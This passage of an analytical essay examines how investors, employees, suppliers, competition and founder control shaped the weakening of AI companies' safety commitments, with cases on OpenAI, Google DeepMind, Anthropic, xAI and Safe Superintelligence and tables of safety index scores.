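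Sincere changes of view are especially hard to identify, since people easily come to believe what suits them. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is a fairly good example of a sincere change, because staff had looked for misuse and found little. The Singularity Institute's reversal is a better one, because the institute gave up the project it was founded to carry out. By contrast, weakening the pause commitments in each case made it easier for the companies to keep building. Their leaders may still have meant what they said, but their reasons deserve more scrutiny than reasons for a change that went against their interests.

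### Employees and suppliers who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against the wrong people. Both companies made it hard for shareholders to push for profit through votes and lawsuits. But they gave large stakes to employees and technology suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders".

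Employees and suppliers usually have reasons to be cautious. An engineer on a salary wants the company to survive and keep paying, but gains little if it becomes ten times as valuable. A supplier mainly wants the company to pay its bills. But young companies can rarely afford to pay everyone in cash, so they offer shares instead. Engineers and suppliers who hold shares can gain a lot if a risky strategy succeeds.

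Researchers and suppliers of computing power have more power than an ordinary shareholder, because the company can't operate without them. Skilled AI researchers can find another job within days, so they risk little by threatening to leave. Computing power is also hard to replace. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

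The chapter's main example is the failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's employees had been waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors. After the dismissal, those investors began pulling out and considered valuing the company at zero. Microsoft's share price also fell on the news. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter suggests that the nonprofit's directors misjudged how staff and Microsoft would react because they were remote from the daily business. If so, protecting a board from shareholders may make it worse at anticipating such reactions.

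One proposed remedy is to tie employees' shares to safety. An engineer might receive 1,000 shares after three years if the company met its safety targets, but only 500 if it didn't. Somebody would have to measure safety, though, and a board that had lost interest in the mission could set easy targets. Some dangers might also appear long after the engineer had received the shares. The chapter therefore suggests an outside referee, perhaps one like Anthropic's trust.

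Another remedy is to borrow money on unusual terms and pay staff and suppliers in cash. Under one proposal, the lender would forgive the loan if the company met its social goals. Under another, the loan would carry low interest but turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. Both depend on lenders who will accept a lower return for the sake of safety, and OpenAI's history suggests there are too few of them.

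### How well does this argument fit the evidence?

The part about shares is plausible because the prospect of owning them had already influenced OpenAI's founders in 2017. The argument also explains how OpenAI's board could have full legal control and still lose within five days.

But the chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened in 2023, and it gives no other worked example. Employees might have threatened to leave because they admired Altman, feared for their jobs or thought the directors had explained themselves badly. A study of who signed the staff letter and how many shares each person owned could help separate these motives, but nobody has published one. The dispute also wasn't clearly about safety, so even proof that staff wanted to protect their shares would not show that they opposed a safety commitment.

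Financial interest does not explain how everyone close to OpenAI acted. Fortune (2025) reports that former employees petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's planned restructuring, though some of them probably still owned shares that the plan would have made more valuable. These employees had already left, however, and resignations could also affect a company's promises. If the people who care most about a commitment resign when it is weakened, those who remain will be more willing to weaken it again, whatever they are paid.

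The chapter also calls the threat from traditional shareholders "virtually nonexistent", which looks wrong after the funding rounds of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's investors didn't need votes to make their funding conditional on a restructuring. Microsoft fits the chapter's argument better because it supplied the computers, but it was also OpenAI's largest investor. The term "superstakeholder" describes the source of Microsoft's power more precisely, but it doesn't make that power a separate explanation from investor pressure.

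The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. The chapter predicted that the company would probably drift, and in February 2026 Anthropic loosened its promise to pause. But there is no sign that staff or suppliers asked for this. That same week, Anthropic risked valuable contracts by refusing the Pentagon's terms, although its employees owned shares that could have lost value.

### What ChatGPT did to Google

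Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but had not released it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, opened it to the public in March, and merged its two AI laboratories in April. In March 2025, Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental, about three weeks before it published a report on the model's safety.

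Google DeepMind had no outside investors of its own and no funding round to prepare for. Google could pay for its chips, so it did not speed up for lack of money or computing power. Its case is the best available evidence that competition can change the behaviour of a laboratory that needs no new investment. But a faster release does not necessarily break a safety commitment, and Google had not promised to keep its chatbots private.

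Alphabet also has shareholders, and its market value fell by about $100 billion in a day in February 2023 after Bard made a mistake in an advertisement. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter gives the similar example of Samsung, which lost more than $120 billion in value as investors worried that it was falling behind in AI. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin held just over half of Alphabet's votes, so other shareholders couldn't have removed its managers. But the managers owned shares and paid staff partly in shares, so they had reason to care about the share price.

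Hassabis's ambition may also have contributed. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission, and added that this is typical of successful founders. By the end of 2025, Gemini was good enough that OpenAI began a "code red" effort to keep up. Google was now putting the same pressure on OpenAI that it had felt itself three years earlier.

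### Could laboratories agree to slow down?

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats the race to skimp on safety as a collective-action problem. Such a race could happen even if every investor were patient. If one of two equally advanced laboratories skips six months of safety tests to reach customers first, the other has a reason to skip its own.

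Felstead thinks the companies could reduce this pressure by testing one another's models, sharing accident reports or agreeing to pause together at certain thresholds. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause could look like one. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation are legal. If competition is the main problem, clear permission to coordinate should help more than a change of investors.

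Companies increasingly include provisions about competitors in their safety policies. OpenAI said in its April 2025 policy that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic made an exception for rivals' models in 2026. These provisions are stronger evidence of competitive pressure than timing alone because the companies gave the reason themselves. But blaming rivals is more flattering than citing investors' wishes or their own desire to win, so the companies would have some reason to emphasise competition even if all three explanations were true.

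Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, blames a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). This helps explain why nobody stopped the companies, but not why they wanted to weaken their promises. It also fits the collective-action account, since a law could hold all the American laboratories to the same standard.

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concludes that competition can weaken ethical oversight even when a company keeps its ethics teams and principles. Frimpong distinguishes this "ethics suppression" from ethics washing, where a company adopts principles mainly to look responsible. The distinction is useful because a review team may be sincere and still have no power to delay a product.

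The study's method can't show that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies that were already known for controversies and faced strong competition, so the study has no companies under less competition to compare them with. As Frimpong acknowledges, a single researcher interpreted public documents, without interviews or internal records. One of the study's main examples, Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, happened about two years before ChatGPT appeared. Frimpong also found less visible conflict over governance at Microsoft but still treated it as a company at risk, so it is unclear what evidence would have counted against competition as the cause.

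### xAI under its founder's control

If outside investors were the main threat, a company firmly controlled by its founder should have kept its commitments better. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and registered it in Nevada as a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 it had dropped that status, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Later that month, xAI announced a $6 billion funding round.

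The timing is consistent with investor pressure, but no known document links the two events. Chen and Mezzanotti's research also suggests that venture investors generally accept public benefit corporations. Musk may instead have wanted fewer obligations. No investor could outvote him, but he still needed other people's money, so xAI can be used to test the effect of shareholder control but not of financial independence.

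xAI also did badly in the Future of Life Institute's ratings, which grade companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and planning for extreme dangers. A score of about 2 is a C. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The later ones are those that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) report.

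| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. Meta, which Zuckerberg controls just as firmly, rose from sixth to fourth, although the reviewers said it had weakened its pause commitment too. Founder control therefore doesn't seem to push companies in one direction. It makes more depend on what the founder wants, and two founders are too few to show what founders generally want.

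The three leading companies' scores hardly changed despite their different owners, which gives some support to the idea that ownership matters less than people expect. But the scores reflect reviewers' judgements of public information and companies' survey answers, and eWeek cautions that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use. A company could improve its score by publishing more, even while weakening a promise.

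### Safe Superintelligence and the promise of no early product

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) that June with two colleagues. They planned to build one product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". Fortune (2024) reports that they also said their team, investors and business model were "all aligned" with this goal. OpenAI had made a similar promise of independence in 2015 as a nonprofit, whereas SSI was selling shares when it made its promise.

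SSI has kept that promise so far. By 26 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, it had released no model, product, research paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch (2026). It had raised roughly $8 billion, hundreds of times more than Webmind. Investors will evidently fund years of AGI research without revenue, at least when they trust the founder and the subject is fashionable.

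Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that SSI could manage with less money than its rivals because it had no customers to serve, while other companies used much of their computing power to run products and much of their researchers' time to add features. He also pointed out that AlexNet needed only two graphics processors. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised only $3 billion in total.

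In July 2026 SSI accepted a large investment from Nvidia, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. SSI said its research was now "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Avoiding products had delayed the company's need for more chips but had not removed it. Nvidia is now both a supplier to SSI and a shareholder in it, the combination the *Harvard Law Review* chapter warns about.

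Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion. It also reports, without naming a source, that some of SSI's investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said in August that SSI would launch its first model within days. No model appeared then, or after another round of rumours in October. If investors were pressing for a launch, Sutskever had resisted them.

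SSI may still release something before it builds superintelligence. Sutskever told Patel that staying out of the market's "rat race" spared a company difficult trade-offs, but that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually. He thought people could not prepare for powerful AI until they had seen it. He said this months before Nvidia invested, which makes it more believable that he had sincerely changed his mind. But the argument would also suit investors who wanted revenue, so an early launch wouldn't by itself show who had persuaded him.

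SSI's secrecy makes its safety much harder to judge than its patience. Its website says it will advance AI "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety "always remains ahead", according to Fortune (2025). SSI gives no test for this, and the Future of Life Institute does not grade the company. SSI is also young. Vicarious spent most of its life as a pure laboratory before it turned to robotics, and SSI's investors have waited less than three years, while a venture fund usually lasts ten.

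### Did investors' money help safety?

There is a reasonable case that investor money helped safety. The companies that score highest in the institute's index are also among the best funded, and some of their safety work is expensive. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in 2026 because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with varied outside testers. A company with little money would struggle to do the same. But xAI raised billions of dollars and still failed, so money makes good testing possible but does not guarantee it.

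A safety budget can also disappear after a company has raised the money. In July 2023, a few months after Microsoft's $10 billion investment, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, working on controlling superhuman AI. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI could afford the promise because of investors' money, but its managers decided how to divide the chips, and no investor is known to have objected.

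The evidence that investors bargained for safety terms is weaker still. DeepMind's founders won the company's safety terms from Google, and public officials set OpenAI's current ones. No investor is known to have refused to fund one of these companies until it adopted a particular safety rule.

A stronger claim is that investors kept cautious companies at the frontier, where others had to pay attention to them. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within the next eight months. Rivals would have had less reason to copy a small laboratory that had run out of money. But rivals can also copy bad examples. According to Axios, the institute's reviewers thought the companies' later changes to their pause commitments had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

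Critics reply that the money intensified the race that made it so hard for companies to be cautious. Microsoft invested its $10 billion within a few months of ChatGPT's launch, and Anthropic soon attracted billions from investors who wanted a share of the same market. Each new laboratory, however careful, gave the others another rival to worry about. Tallinn's hope of displacing less careful investors became much less plausible once companies were buying all the chips they could get.

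How much harm this did depends on what would have happened otherwise. Google would probably have continued its research without OpenAI or Anthropic, but it had kept LaMDA private and might have waited longer to release a chatbot. A slower race would have given safety researchers more time but left them with less money and weaker models to study. The extra funding has not yet produced a convincing plan for preventing an existential catastrophe. In December 2025, the institute's reviewers gave every company they assessed a D or an F for existential safety.
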